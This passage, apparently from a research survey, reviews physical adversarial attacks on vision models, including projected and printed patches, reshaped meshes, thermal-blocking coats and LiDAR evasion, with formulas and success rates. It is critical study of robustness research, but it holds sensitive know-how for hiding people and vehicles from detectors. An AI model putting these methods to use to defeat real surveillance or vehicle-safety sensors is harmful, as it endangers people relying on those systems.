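| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

When the optimisation included the printer and camera, changes of four levels were enough to make the classifier get every photograph wrong. The classifier still got half of those pictures right when given the digital files, which suggests that the optimisation had fitted them to this printer and camera, much as an ordinary attack fits an image to one pixel grid.

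The test used only six pictures and photographed each printout once, so the prints might do much worse at another angle or with another phone. "Imperceptible" here refers to a small numerical limit, not to a test on viewers. The attacker also needs the classifier's gradients, the printer that will make the final copy and a camera like the one under attack.

Xu and colleagues then tested patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, instead of using a printer and camera. They measured a detector's average precision, a score that falls when it misses objects or reports false ones. Across 20 scenes, a patch designed using the simulator lowered the score from 43.3% to 4.2% by changing a painting by up to eight levels per pixel. A patch designed without the simulator lowered it only to 38.7%, even with no limit on its colours.

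Printing a sheet at every step is slow, so Biton and colleagues use a projector. Their framework, PAPLA, projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, updates the patch and repeats. The final attack uses the same projector, so the patch has already been adjusted to the real surface, light and camera. The table gives one detector's confidence in four objects, including a model car 33 centimetres long. The last column shows the higher of the two confidences from the camera's two lenses.

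| Object | Printed sticker, one lens | PAPLA, one lens | PAPLA, higher of two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

PAPLA did far better than the stickers, but the stickers were both optimised on a computer and printed in ink, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Projecting the computer-optimised patches would have done so. The projector also changed the image about four times as much as the stickers did, measured by Euclidean distance, perhaps because its light spilled beyond the patch. Confidence rose with a second lens, which suggests that the patterns depended on the exact viewpoint.

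In 81 further runs with the model car, distance had the clearest effect. The patch typically lowered the detector's confidence by less than 1% from half a metre, by 16% from one metre and by 77% from 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance, the detector missed the car even without a patch, so PAPLA worked best where the detector was already close to failing.

PAPLA's effect also depends on the surface's colour. It reduced the detector's confidence to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 45% on a blue cup. Biton and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates different lighting, though these runs covered only 100 to 400 lux, ordinary indoor light. In a separate outdoor test, a detector stopped detecting a parked car, and its confidence in a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39.

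To use PAPLA, the attacker has to keep a projector and a camera in sight of a stationary object with a suitable surface. The attacker also needs a detector from which to compute each update. Biton and colleagues recommend printed patches for moving objects and acknowledge that projected patches may attract attention.

### Larger areas of uniform colour

Total variation allows gradual blends of colour, whereas *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) builds patches from flat regions with sharp edges. At every step, the method groups nearby pixels of similar colour into a few thousand clusters and gives each cluster its average colour. When the camera moves back, colours mix at the edges of a region but not in its interior, as long as the region still covers several camera pixels.

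Each pixel then gets the average gradient of its cluster. If a cluster has four pixels with gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0, all four get a gradient of 1. The program regroups the pixels at the next step, so the borders can move as the colours change. Earlier methods fixed the regions before the optimisation began.

The patches hide people from the YOLOv2 detector, and the attacker has access to its gradients. In digital tests, a random pattern lowered average precision from 100% to 92.2%, an older patch without clusters lowered it to 25.0%, and two clustered patches lowered it to 22.2% and 16.3%. The improvement from clustering is less certain than it looks, because the two clustered patches differed only in having 4,000 and 3,600 clusters, but their results were 5.9 points apart. That is about twice the 2.8-point difference between the older patch and the weaker clustered one.

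For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. They filmed from two to nine metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. The screen kept every patch at the same size and position, which makes the comparison fair, but the test did not include printed patches. The clustered patches beat the older one at most distances, though the scores fluctuated.

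Both kinds of patch failed in most of the positions tested with real people. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on detectors they had not optimised the patches for, and wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported".

### Projecting for several viewpoints

PAPLA optimises its pattern for one camera position, whereas Han, Deng and Huang (2026) optimise a single projected pattern for 18 in *VIPA*. They first photograph the object from each position under several test patterns, then use the photographs to build a differentiable 3D simulation of the scene. The simulation models the projector's brightness and blur, the room's light and how the surface reflects light. The attack then averages its loss over all 18 simulated views and three classifiers.

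A projector can only add light, so it can't make a surface darker than it already is under the room's lighting. The optimisation therefore starts from a plain grey projection, so that every part of the pattern can become brighter or darker.

Han and colleagues projected the finished patterns onto five scenes and photographed each from 20 new positions. The classifiers gave a wrong label in 74.9% of attempts and the attacker's target label in 32.0%. With an earlier projector method that optimises for one view, the rates were 56.9% and 18.8%.

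In three other scenes, they varied the number of views used in the optimisation. Increasing it from one to 18 raised untargeted success from 50.7% to 90.9% and targeted success from 10.2% to 51.5%. Both 18-view rates are well above those in the first five scenes, which used the same number of views, so success must depend heavily on the scene. In the one scene for which they list the camera positions, the range of distances was small, between 63 and 75 centimetres from the object.

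They call the method "classifier-agnostic", but they tested it on the same three classifiers they used to optimise the patterns. It needs the gradients of all three and 45 minutes to an hour of computing for each scene. The object must not move during that time or during the attack, since even a slight shift can misplace the pattern. Dark objects are also difficult because they absorb much of the projected light.

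## Changing an object's shape, lighting or pose

Athalye and colleagues changed only the turtle's colours, which kept the rendered image a linear function of the texture. A surface's appearance in a photograph also depends on its shape, its material, the light and its position relative to the camera. An attacker can change any of these, but their effects on the image are less simple.

### How a gradient reaches a vertex

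3D software usually stores a shape as a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles. Each corner, or vertex, has three coordinates. To reshape the object with gradients, the attacker needs to know how moving each vertex would change the probability of the target label.

On a plain matt surface, a vertex affects the picture mainly through shading. The positions of a triangle's corners determine its normal $n$, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface. A simple renderer then gives the triangle the colour

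$$c=t\Big(a+\sum_k \ell_k\max(d_k\cdot n,\,0)\Big)$$

where $t$ is the surface's own colour, $a$ is the background light, $\ell_k$ is the brightness of lamp $k$ and $d_k$ is the direction towards it. A triangle that faces a lamp is bright, and one that slants away is darker. The last step, rasterisation, works out which triangle appears at each pixel.

A differentiable renderer runs this calculation backwards. With $I$ for the image and $v$ for a vertex, the chain rule gives

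$$\frac{\partial \log P(y_t\mid I)}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial \log P(y_t\mid I)}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial n}\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial v}$$

The first factor comes from the classifier and the second from the shading formula. For the third, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, give

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial v}=\frac{h\,n^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the shortest vector joining the vertex to the opposite edge. Pushing the vertex straight out of the surface by a small distance $\delta$ therefore tilts the triangle by $\delta/\lVert h\rVert$ radians. If the triangle is 5 millimetres high, a push of 0.1 millimetres tilts it by about 1.1 degrees. With a lamp 45 degrees off to one side, that can change the lamp's contribution by 2%. If the triangle is only 1 millimetre high, the same push can change it by about 10%. Small triangles give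 the attacker more control over shading, and Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices before attacking.

Moving a vertex can also shift the object's outline, and the effect on the image is harder to differentiate. A pixel at the edge shows either the object or the background, so a tiny movement usually leaves its colour unchanged but occasionally changes it completely. The Neural Mesh Renderer, a common program, approximates the gradient by replacing this jump with a gradual blend. Liu and colleagues ignore the outline, because an infinitely small movement doesn't change which surfaces are visible. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) counter that reshaping an object so slightly is "effectively similar" to repainting it. That is fair for a single photograph, but unlike paint, the shading changes when the light moves.

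### MeshAdv

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, tested shape separately from colour by using 3D models with one uniform colour. The models came from seven classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. To find an altered mesh $S'$, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(S')=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(S')+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{q\in N(i)}\lVert \Delta v_i-\Delta v_q\rVert_2^2$$

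The first term is low when the classifier gives the rendered mesh the target label. The second penalizes differences between each vertex's displacement $\Delta v_i$ and those of its neighbours $N(i)$. If one vertex with six neighbours moves by $\delta$ and the others stay still, the penalty is $12\delta^2$, because the sum counts each pair twice. If the whole object moves by $\delta$, the penalty is zero. The second term therefore discourages roughness, much as total variation does for printed patterns, but doesn't directly limit how far a vertex can move.

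Xiao and colleagues sampled 72 combinations of camera position and lighting for each class, keeping only those in which two classifiers, DenseNet and Inception v3, both recognised the unaltered object. They then tried to get each rendering misclassified as each of the other six classes, for a total of 3,024 targeted attacks per classifier. Changing the shape worked 100% of the time on DenseNet and 99.8% on Inception v3. With the hardest target for each class, the rate on Inception v3 was 98.6%. The largest displacements were in sharply curved areas close to the camera, where a small movement changes the surface normals most.

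To test whether people still recognised the objects, Xiao and colleagues showed each picture for two seconds to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who chose between the true class and the target class. The workers were right in 99.3% of 3,820 trials, so the attack had not simply turned an aeroplane into a bicycle. But the workers didn't have to say whether anything looked wrong, and a person can easily recognise an aeroplane that is visibly dented, so the study only weakly supports the claim that the changes are "barely noticeable".

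The near-perfect rates apply to meshes that each had to fool the classifier from only one camera position in one kind of light. Xiao and colleagues also optimised individual meshes for several camera angles at once, then tested them from 20 new angles in the same range. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Views in the optimisation | 15° range | 35° range | 60° range |
|---|---|---|---|
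| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

With 15 views spread over 60 degrees, the shape attack succeeded slightly less than half the time. Athalye and colleagues' painted objects averaged an 83.4% success rate over all orientations in simulation. The comparison isn't quite fair to the shape attack, because the painted objects could change quite visibly and their optimisation kept drawing new views. In the 60-degree range, every five extra views raised the shape attack's success rate by ten percentage points, with no sign of levelling off, so new views at every step might have helped considerably.

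The attack also depended on the renderer. The Neural Mesh Renderer leaves out shadows and light that bounces between surfaces, so Xiao and colleagues redrew the single-view meshes in Mitsuba, a slower program that simulates light more realistically. With the same camera and lights, the classifiers still gave a wrong label about 60% of the time, but rarely the target label. On Inception v3, the rate of wrong labels ranged from 32.1% for meshes aimed at "chair" to 83.3% for those aimed at "bicycle". The results table doesn't include unaltered meshes redrawn in Mitsuba, so the attack may not have caused some of these errors.

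Xiao and colleagues then tried scenes in which the attacker doesn't know the camera position or lighting. Their program estimates the camera position from the object's outline and the lighting from its brightness, then optimises the mesh with small random errors added to both estimates. When an airliner altered this way was rendered in Mitsuba, the classifier gave it the target label, "hammerhead". In another scene, adding an altered model rabbit made a detector miss a chair. These are single examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

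All of these results are renderings, and Xiao and colleagues didn't print any of the meshes. A printed copy would have small shape errors, and by the arithmetic above, an error of 0.1 millimetres can change the shading of a small triangle as much as a deliberate push of that size. The plastic might be shiny, which the shading formula doesn't account for, and the room's lamps might not be where they were in the rendering. The camera would add noise and blur. Miao and colleagues did print altered shapes, but their classifiers worked on 3D scans, in which shading hardly matters.

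### Surface normals, materials and lamps

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017), Zeng, Liu and colleagues compared attacks on pixels with attacks on three physical properties: surface normals, lighting and material (how the surface reflects light). They rendered 233 pictures of everyday objects that two classifiers recognised, and capped the change to any pixel at 18 brightness levels. The attacks were untargeted. A higher number in the last column means a more visible change to the picture.

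| What the attack changes | Success on AlexNet | Success on ResNet-34 | Size of change on ResNet-34 (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% | 55.2 |
| All three physical properties | 94.4% | 94.9% | 16.4 |

Changing surface normals gave by far the best results of the three. However, the program edited a flat map with one normal for each point in the picture, and neighbouring normals in such a map may not fit together into any real surface. Xiao and colleagues raise this objection. Moving vertices avoids the problem because the normals then always come from an actual mesh.

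Zeng and colleagues also used Blender, a more realistic renderer, where they could adjust only 14 numbers, which set the lighting and the object's colour, position and rotation. Attacks that changed these numbers succeeded on 14 of 102 pictures with AlexNet and 6 with ResNet-34, whereas attacks that changed pixels succeeded on 99 and 102 respectively.

Liu and colleagues got much better results from lighting. They described the light around an object with 147 numbers and allowed noticeable changes to it. They optimised the light or shape over views of an object that their classifier recognised, then tested the result on new views. When they optimised over one view, adversarial lighting worked on 29.4% of the new views and adversarial shapes on 0.6%. With five views, the rates were 64.2% and 3.6%.

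The two studies probably disagree about lighting because of the limits they set on changes. A cap of 18 levels on every pixel rules out most noticeable changes to a lamp. Lighting attacks may also carry over to new views better than shape attacks because the same lamps light the object wherever the camera goes, while a dent matters only from some angles. But lighting attacks require control of the light, which Xiao and colleagues consider unrealistic in the open. Attacks also became harder to find when Liu and colleagues restricted the light to a sky model with three adjustable numbers.

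Changing the shape alone did produce a familiar error. After Liu and colleagues moved points on the surface of a rendered sea turtle, the classifier labelled it "assault rifle" with 87% confidence. This result was for a single view, and the 3.6% figure suggests that the error would rarely have persisted from other angles.

### Why physical parameters are harder to attack

In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, a pixel attack works because each small change has the same sign as the pixel's weight. Turning up a lamp brightens many pixels together. If half the weights are positive and half negative, randomly arranged, the effects mostly cancel, as they do for random noise. An attacker with several lamps can look for a combination that helps, but can't match the signs of 268,203 weights by adjusting 14 or even 147 numbers.

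Zeng and colleagues give much the same explanation, that changing one lamp or material affects many pixels at once. They tried to reproduce already computed pixel perturbations by adjusting the normals, lighting and material, and AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only 8 cases. Repainting the surface point by point could produce the perturbations, but almost no other change an attacker could make to the object would.

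MeshAdv also changes a physical property, but it almost always works from a fixed view, because a mesh has thousands of vertices and each affects only a small part of the image. So the difficulty seems to depend more on how many things the attacker can adjust, and how local their effects are, than on whether they are physical.

The search can also fail to find an attack that exists. Alcorn and colleagues changed only an object's pose, aiming for wrong labels that they already knew to be reachable. Random search hit the target in 78% of trials. Estimating the gradient by rendering the object in slightly different poses raised this to 92%, but the approximate gradients from a differentiable renderer gave only 32%. They caution that the 32% figure isn't directly comparable, because that renderer also produced lower-quality images. Still, a gradient is not much use if the target label's probability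 rises and falls sharply every few degrees of rotation. Zeng and colleagues also accept that a better optimiser might find more physical attacks, so their low success rates may partly reflect the search they used.

### Unaltered objects at odd angles

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception v3 on renderings of 30 detailed 3D models of things found near roads, such as school buses and traffic lights. It labelled 83.2% of the renderings correctly from ordinary upright views. When the researchers rotated and positioned the unaltered objects at random, the median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%.

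Some of the errors behind that figure must be due to objects that looked small, because the random positions covered a wide range of distances and most of the correct answers came from close up. Some of the poses, such as an upside-down school bus, are also rare in practice. But rotating an object by about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the classifier got right was typically enough to cause an error. Alcorn and colleagues chose these starting poses at random, so the classifier may already have been close to getting some of them wrong. They also found that ball-shaped objects fared much better, which fits the perfect results for Athalye and colleagues' unaltered baseball.

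An attacker can search for angles from which a classifier fails. ViewFool, a method from 2022, does this using only photographs of the object. According to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), it first builds a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs how a scene looks from any direction. It then optimises a distribution of camera positions, with an extra term that rewards spreading them out so that the attack doesn't depend on a single angle. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, extended the search to several separate clusters of viewpoints and used it to build a test set called ImageNet-V+.

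The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places such attacks on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar inputs. The boundary is easier to draw for objects than for pictures. A photograph is an adversarial example under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition if an attacker chose the pose to fool the classifier. But the bus itself is not an adversarial object, because nobody has changed its colours or shape, and anyone can undo the attack by turning the bus over or moving the camera. Alcorn and colleagues describe naming an object in an arbitrary pose as an "ill-posed task", though a person could easily name the objects in many of their pictures.

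An untargeted success rate means little unless researchers also photograph an unaltered copy of the object in the same poses and light. If a classifier mislabels an altered bus in 97% of random poses, the alteration may have achieved nothing, because the classifier might mislabel an unaltered bus just as often. Lighting can also cause errors. When Liu and colleagues projected various lighting patterns onto real oranges, ordinary classifiers labelled only 4.6% of 500 photographs correctly. One remedy, used by Xiao and colleagues, is to count only views in which the classifier recognises the unaltered object.

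The same correction weakens Alcorn and colleagues' evidence that adversarial poses transfer between models. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 had confidently mislabelled, but it also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing the poses with Inception v3 made almost no difference.

Targeted attacks have a much lower baseline if the attacker chooses the target in advance. Random poses of the 30 objects together produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so someone who picks a label after looking through enough photographs of an ordinary bus can claim a successful targeted attack. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their target labels, such as "rifle" and "espresso", at random beforehand.

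### Models built from photographs

Attacks on meshes start from an existing 3D model, but an attacker who wants to disguise a particular car may have only photographs of it. Gaussian splatting can turn a set of photographs into a 3D scene made of many soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size in each direction, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. To draw a view, the program projects the blobs onto the image and blends those that overlap. Every step is differentiable, so the program can fit the blobs to the photographs and then backpropagate gradients from a detector to the blobs' colours.

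In ordinary Gaussian splatting, a blob's colour depends on the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce reflections. This causes a problem for physical attacks, because an optimiser can make a door red from the left and green from the right, which no ordinary paint would do. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses this in an attack called CLOAK, which makes a car look normal from the ground and like asphalt from above. CLOAK alters the scene file, so it threatens systems that use such files but provides little evidence about what anyone could build.

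In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to design a pattern that can go on a real vehicle. Their method gives each blob a fixed surface colour, roughness, metallic quality and normal, and calculates the effect of the light separately. The attack changes the surface colour, which stays the same from every direction, while the simulation varies the light. Like MaxOT, the method searches for the camera angles, distances and lighting in which the attack does worst and concentrates on those. Lou and colleagues report that it lowered vehicle detectors' average precision by 6.56% more than the best earlier methods in simulation and 6.12% more in physical tests. These gains are modest for a much more realistic simulation, and the method changes only a vehicle's colours, not its shape.

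### Sensors that measure distance or heat

Colour matters little to LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, or to a thermal camera. *OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hid pedestrians from LiDAR detectors by having them carry ordinary objects such as an umbrella or a folding chair. A program selected from 13 objects and chose how to hold them, so there was no need to print a human-sized shape. In outdoor tests with a stationary vehicle, the attack succeeded 81.6% to 90.6% of the time, depending on the detector. In a separate comparison across six detectors, random choices from the program's options averaged 71.0%, against 87.7% for optimised ones. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from simply carrying something bulky. Optimisation made a bigger difference in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (Zhu, Huang and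 colleagues, 2026), which used 3D models of a person and a coat to decide where to fix 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside a real coat. The squares block body heat and look dark to a thermal camera, but the coat looks normal to people. Indoors, the detector missed the wearer in 80.11% of images, compared with 26.53% with the same number of squares placed at random and 7.12% with an ordinary coat. The effect weakened quickly beyond eight metres.

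## Fooling classifiers the attacker has not seen

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker had the gradients of the model under attack. Someone attacking another person's camera usually lacks them and has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. Nobody seems to have published a test of the original turtle on any classifier except Inception v3. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists the turtle as lacking transfer in a table comparing 3D attacks but reports no test of it.

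### Why errors carry over

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that large ImageNet networks have gradients roughly at right angles to one another for the same picture. Transfer between these networks therefore does not fit the simple explanation suggested by the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which two networks learn similar weights, so a perturbation that matches the signs of one set will mostly match the other.

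Errors still transferred between those networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues took 100 photographs that five networks all recognised, altered them to fool one network and showed the results to the other four. The second network got between 5% and 39% of the pictures right, depending on the pair. Attacks didn't necessarily transfer better between networks of similar design. Pictures made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those made for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which are closely related to ResNet-50.

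These perturbations were large, with a typical change of about 23 brightness levels per value. Perturbations of less than 2 levels also fooled the network they were made for, but transferred poorly. A linear estimate shows why size might matter. Suppose the two networks' gradients are equally long and 84 degrees apart. A push along the first gradient then raises the second network's score by a tenth as much as the first's. If 2 levels are enough to fool the first network, the second needs about 20. Real networks aren't linear over such distances, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that an attack has to go well past the surrogate's boundary to cross another network's.

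*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the second model's decision boundary lies relative to the original and altered inputs. This is close to a definition of transfer, and it leaves open the harder question of why separately trained networks have boundaries in similar places. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured this similarity in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They found that the adversarial examples for one model span a space of about 25 dimensions, that two models share a significant part of this space, and that their boundaries lie close together even in directions unrelated to an attack.

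Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

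$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Some features help a network classify ordinary photographs, so training favours them, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Two networks with similar training data are likely to learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that reverses them will then affect both networks.

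To test this, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a random wrong label and perturbed it slightly until a network output that label. The pictures all looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. If the perturbations had been quirks of the first network, the second would have learnt nothing useful from them. The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that don't.

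### Why a chosen label is harder

A targeted attack transfers only if the second network also scores the attacker's chosen label above the 999 others. Two networks that label turtles the same way may still have different boundaries between "rifle" and "revolver". Liu, Chen and colleagues found that targeted examples made by existing methods "almost never transfer" with their target labels.

Part of the difficulty came from how attackers optimised. The usual loss is $-\log P(y_t\mid x')$. If $z_t$ is the target's logit and $P$ its probability, then

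$$\frac{\partial(-\log P)}{\partial z_t}=-(1-P)$$

The slope has size 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore almost stops once the surrogate is confident, even though it may have to go further to fool another model. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists this vanishing gradient among the special problems of targeted attacks. One remedy is to use $-z_t$ as the loss, because its slope with respect to $z_t$ stays constant.

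According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao, Liu and Larson showed in 2021 that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks after a few iterations. With enough iterations, even a conventional attack combined with simple transfer methods did well, and using the logit loss improved the results further. But targeted transfer can still be poor between different kinds of network. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), attacks that used the logit loss reached the target label on unseen transformers less than 30% of the time, whichever surrogate they started from.

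Printing can further reduce an attack's success on unseen classifiers. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes a test with 100 targeted images, printed on 10-centimetre squares of paper and photographed from 10 centimetres away. An earlier attack called CleanSheet transferred fairly well when the images were used as files, but much less well when they were printed and photographed.

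### TT3D

A texture can overfit its surrogate just as it can overfit one view. EOT keeps drawing new views, but every view goes through the same network, so the optimisation can exploit details that only this network responds to. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with an extended version of MeshAdv that adjusts the colour of each vertex as well as its position. The surrogate, ResNet-101, assigned the target label in 99.9% of views, while ten other classifiers did so in 0.8% to 8.7%.

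Their own method, TT3D, reconstructs an object as a neural radiance field from a few photographs. In the original form of this technique, one network stores the whole object and gives a colour and a density for any point in space. A grid-based version instead stores learned numbers on a 3D grid. To find the colour at a point, the program looks up the numbers there and passes them through a small network. It finds the density in the same way, using a second grid and a second small network.

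A standard algorithm called marching cubes then converts the densities into a mesh. If $G$ is the colour grid and $M$ the small network that goes with it, a vertex at position $x$ has the colour

$$c=M(G(x))$$

The baseline attack changes each vertex colour $c$ separately, whereas TT3D changes the numbers in the grid $G$ and the weights of the network $M$. Neighbouring vertices use the same part of the grid and all vertices share $M$, so the optimiser has much less freedom to give each vertex an arbitrary colour. Huang and colleagues think this restriction is what protects against overfitting.

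TT3D also moves the vertices slightly. It does this on the mesh itself, because adjusting the geometry grid badly deformed the object. With $V$ for the vertex positions, $I_v$ for the rendering from viewpoint $v$ and $L$ for the surrogate's loss on the target label, the full problem is

$$\min_{G,M,V}\ \mathbb{E}_v\big[L(I_v,y_t)\big]+\beta\,(\lambda_1R_{rgb}+\lambda_2R_{cd}+\lambda_3R_{lap}+\lambda_4R_{edge})$$

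The four penalties keep the object looking natural. $R_{rgb}$ is the average squared difference between renderings of the altered object and the original, and $R_{cd}$ keeps the vertices near their old positions. $R_{lap}$ discourages the surface from passing through itself, and $R_{edge}$ keeps it smooth. As in the turtle's optimisation, the program also varies the simulated pose, distance, contrast and blur.

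Huang and colleagues tested 100 objects with random target labels, each in 100 random views. The table gives success rates for objects made with ResNet-101 as the surrogate.

| What the attack adjusts | On ResNet-101 | On ten other classifiers | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position of each vertex | 99.9% | 0.8% to 8.7% | 3% |
| Small network | 56.9% | 22.9% to 56.2% | 33% |
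| Grid | 80.9% | 37.3% to 80.6% | 53% |
| Grid and small network (TT3D) | 89.0% | 51.5% to 89.1% | 65% |

TT3D has a lower success rate than the baseline on the surrogate but a much higher one on the other classifiers, as expected if it overfits less. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, its success rate on the other ten classifiers averaged 51%, compared with 2% for the baseline. Moving the vertices contributed fairly little. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, moving them added between 0.4 and 6.3 percentage points on nine of the ten classifiers, and 16 on DenseNet-121.

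The baseline is weak, though. Huang and colleagues put no limit on its colour changes, and it used neither the logit loss nor a second surrogate, so 3% may understate what an attacker could achieve by editing colours directly. Athalye and colleagues also adjusted the turtle's texture directly against a single network, so "rifle" would probably transfer badly too. The baseline can't confirm this, because it was a different attack on different objects.

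Allowing larger changes to an object's appearance improves transfer. When Huang and colleagues cut $\beta$ from 1,000 to 100, the success rate rose above 80% on most classifiers, and when they raised it to 10,000, every classifier still gave the target label more than 30% of the time. They consider it an advantage that the resulting textures are "semantically meaningful" rather than noisy, but this also raises a doubt about what transferred. If an altered loaf of bread carries a pattern that looks a little like a stove, many networks may output "stove" because they have all learned to recognise stoves. Showing people only the added pattern would test this, but Huang and colleagues assessed naturalness with numerical measures of image similarity, not human judges.

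Huang and colleagues also rendered the objects in two programs that the optimisation had not used. The average on the ten unseen classifiers fell from 65% to 49% in MeshLab and 48% in Blender. They report "no significant performance degradation", but a loss of about a quarter is substantial.

Huang and colleagues also tested two models that are not classifiers. Grounding DINO, which locates objects named in a text prompt, found the target object with a confidence above 0.5 in 76.94% of cases. They give no rate for unaltered objects, and a detector prompted with "stove" might draw a box around a loaf if the picture contains nothing else. BLIP, a captioning model, mentioned the target in 32.33% of 300 renderings. This result is more convincing because BLIP was not given the target's name.

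### Twenty printed objects

Huang and colleagues printed 20 of their objects in colour, ten for each surrogate. They stood each object on a surface and filmed it with a smartphone, moving the phone about 360 degrees around it and leaving out the underside. Each circuit took about 20 seconds and gave 200 frames, and they repeated it with three backgrounds. The success rate on the surrogates was between 76% and 92%, depending on the background.

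The same videos also went through the ten unseen classifiers. The table compares these results, averaged over the three backgrounds, with the earlier renderings.

| Classifier | Made for ResNet-101, rendered | Made for ResNet-101, printed | Made for DenseNet-121, rendered | Made for DenseNet-121, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 89% | 83% | 97% | 82% |
| ResNet-152 | 79% | 78% | 60% | 38% |
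| Inception v3 | 55% | 56% | 44% | 35% |
| VGG-16 | 58% | 27% | 58% | 39% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 59% | 30% | 41% | 33% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 70% | 68% | 55% | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 56% | 47% | 36% | 28% |
| Average of all ten unseen | 65% | 52% | 51% | 38% |

So a solid object can make a classifier output a chosen wrong label even if the attacker has never had access to that classifier. The 38% success rate is far above chance for a classifier with a thousand labels. The attack is less useful to an attacker who needs a dependable result, because the rate ranged from 21% to 90% depending on the classifier and background, and an attacker without access can't know in advance which rate will apply.

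As in the turtle video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these percentages are less precise than they look. With ten objects per surrogate, one object that always fails lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. The renderings covered 100 objects, but the researchers printed only ten of them per surrogate, so some of the differences between the columns may come from which objects they printed. Results also varied with the background. Objects made for ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-50 in 42% of frames against one background and in 85% against another.

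All eleven classifiers sort pictures into ImageNet's labels. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that models trained on the same data share weaknesses, this setting favours transfer, and a company's private model trained on its own photographs and labels could be harder to fool.

### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can average over models just as EOT averages over views, and Brown and colleagues did so for their toaster sticker. Liu, Chen and colleagues had introduced the idea for targeted images. As *Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets it out, the attacker solves

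$$\min_{x'}\ -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i J_i(x',y_t)\Big)+\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

where $J_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the target and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The position of the logarithm matters. Suppose two surrogates with equal weights give the target 90% and 1%. Raising the second figure to 2% improves this objective by only 0.01. If the attacker averaged the logarithms instead, as EOT does over views, the same change would count for 0.35, so the optimisation would work much harder on the model that it had not yet fooled.

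This method was the first to make a large share of targeted images transfer with their target labels. Some of the images also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't know its model or training data, and its list of labels was very different from ImageNet's.

Combining models is harder for an object than for an image file, because a texture has fewer values to adjust and has to work from many sides. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, address this with a method called JMOF, which designs car camouflage to make detectors miss the vehicle. They choose surrogates by comparing gradients. For models $a$ and $b$ with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$, the similarity is

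$$S(a,b)=\frac{\langle g_a,g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

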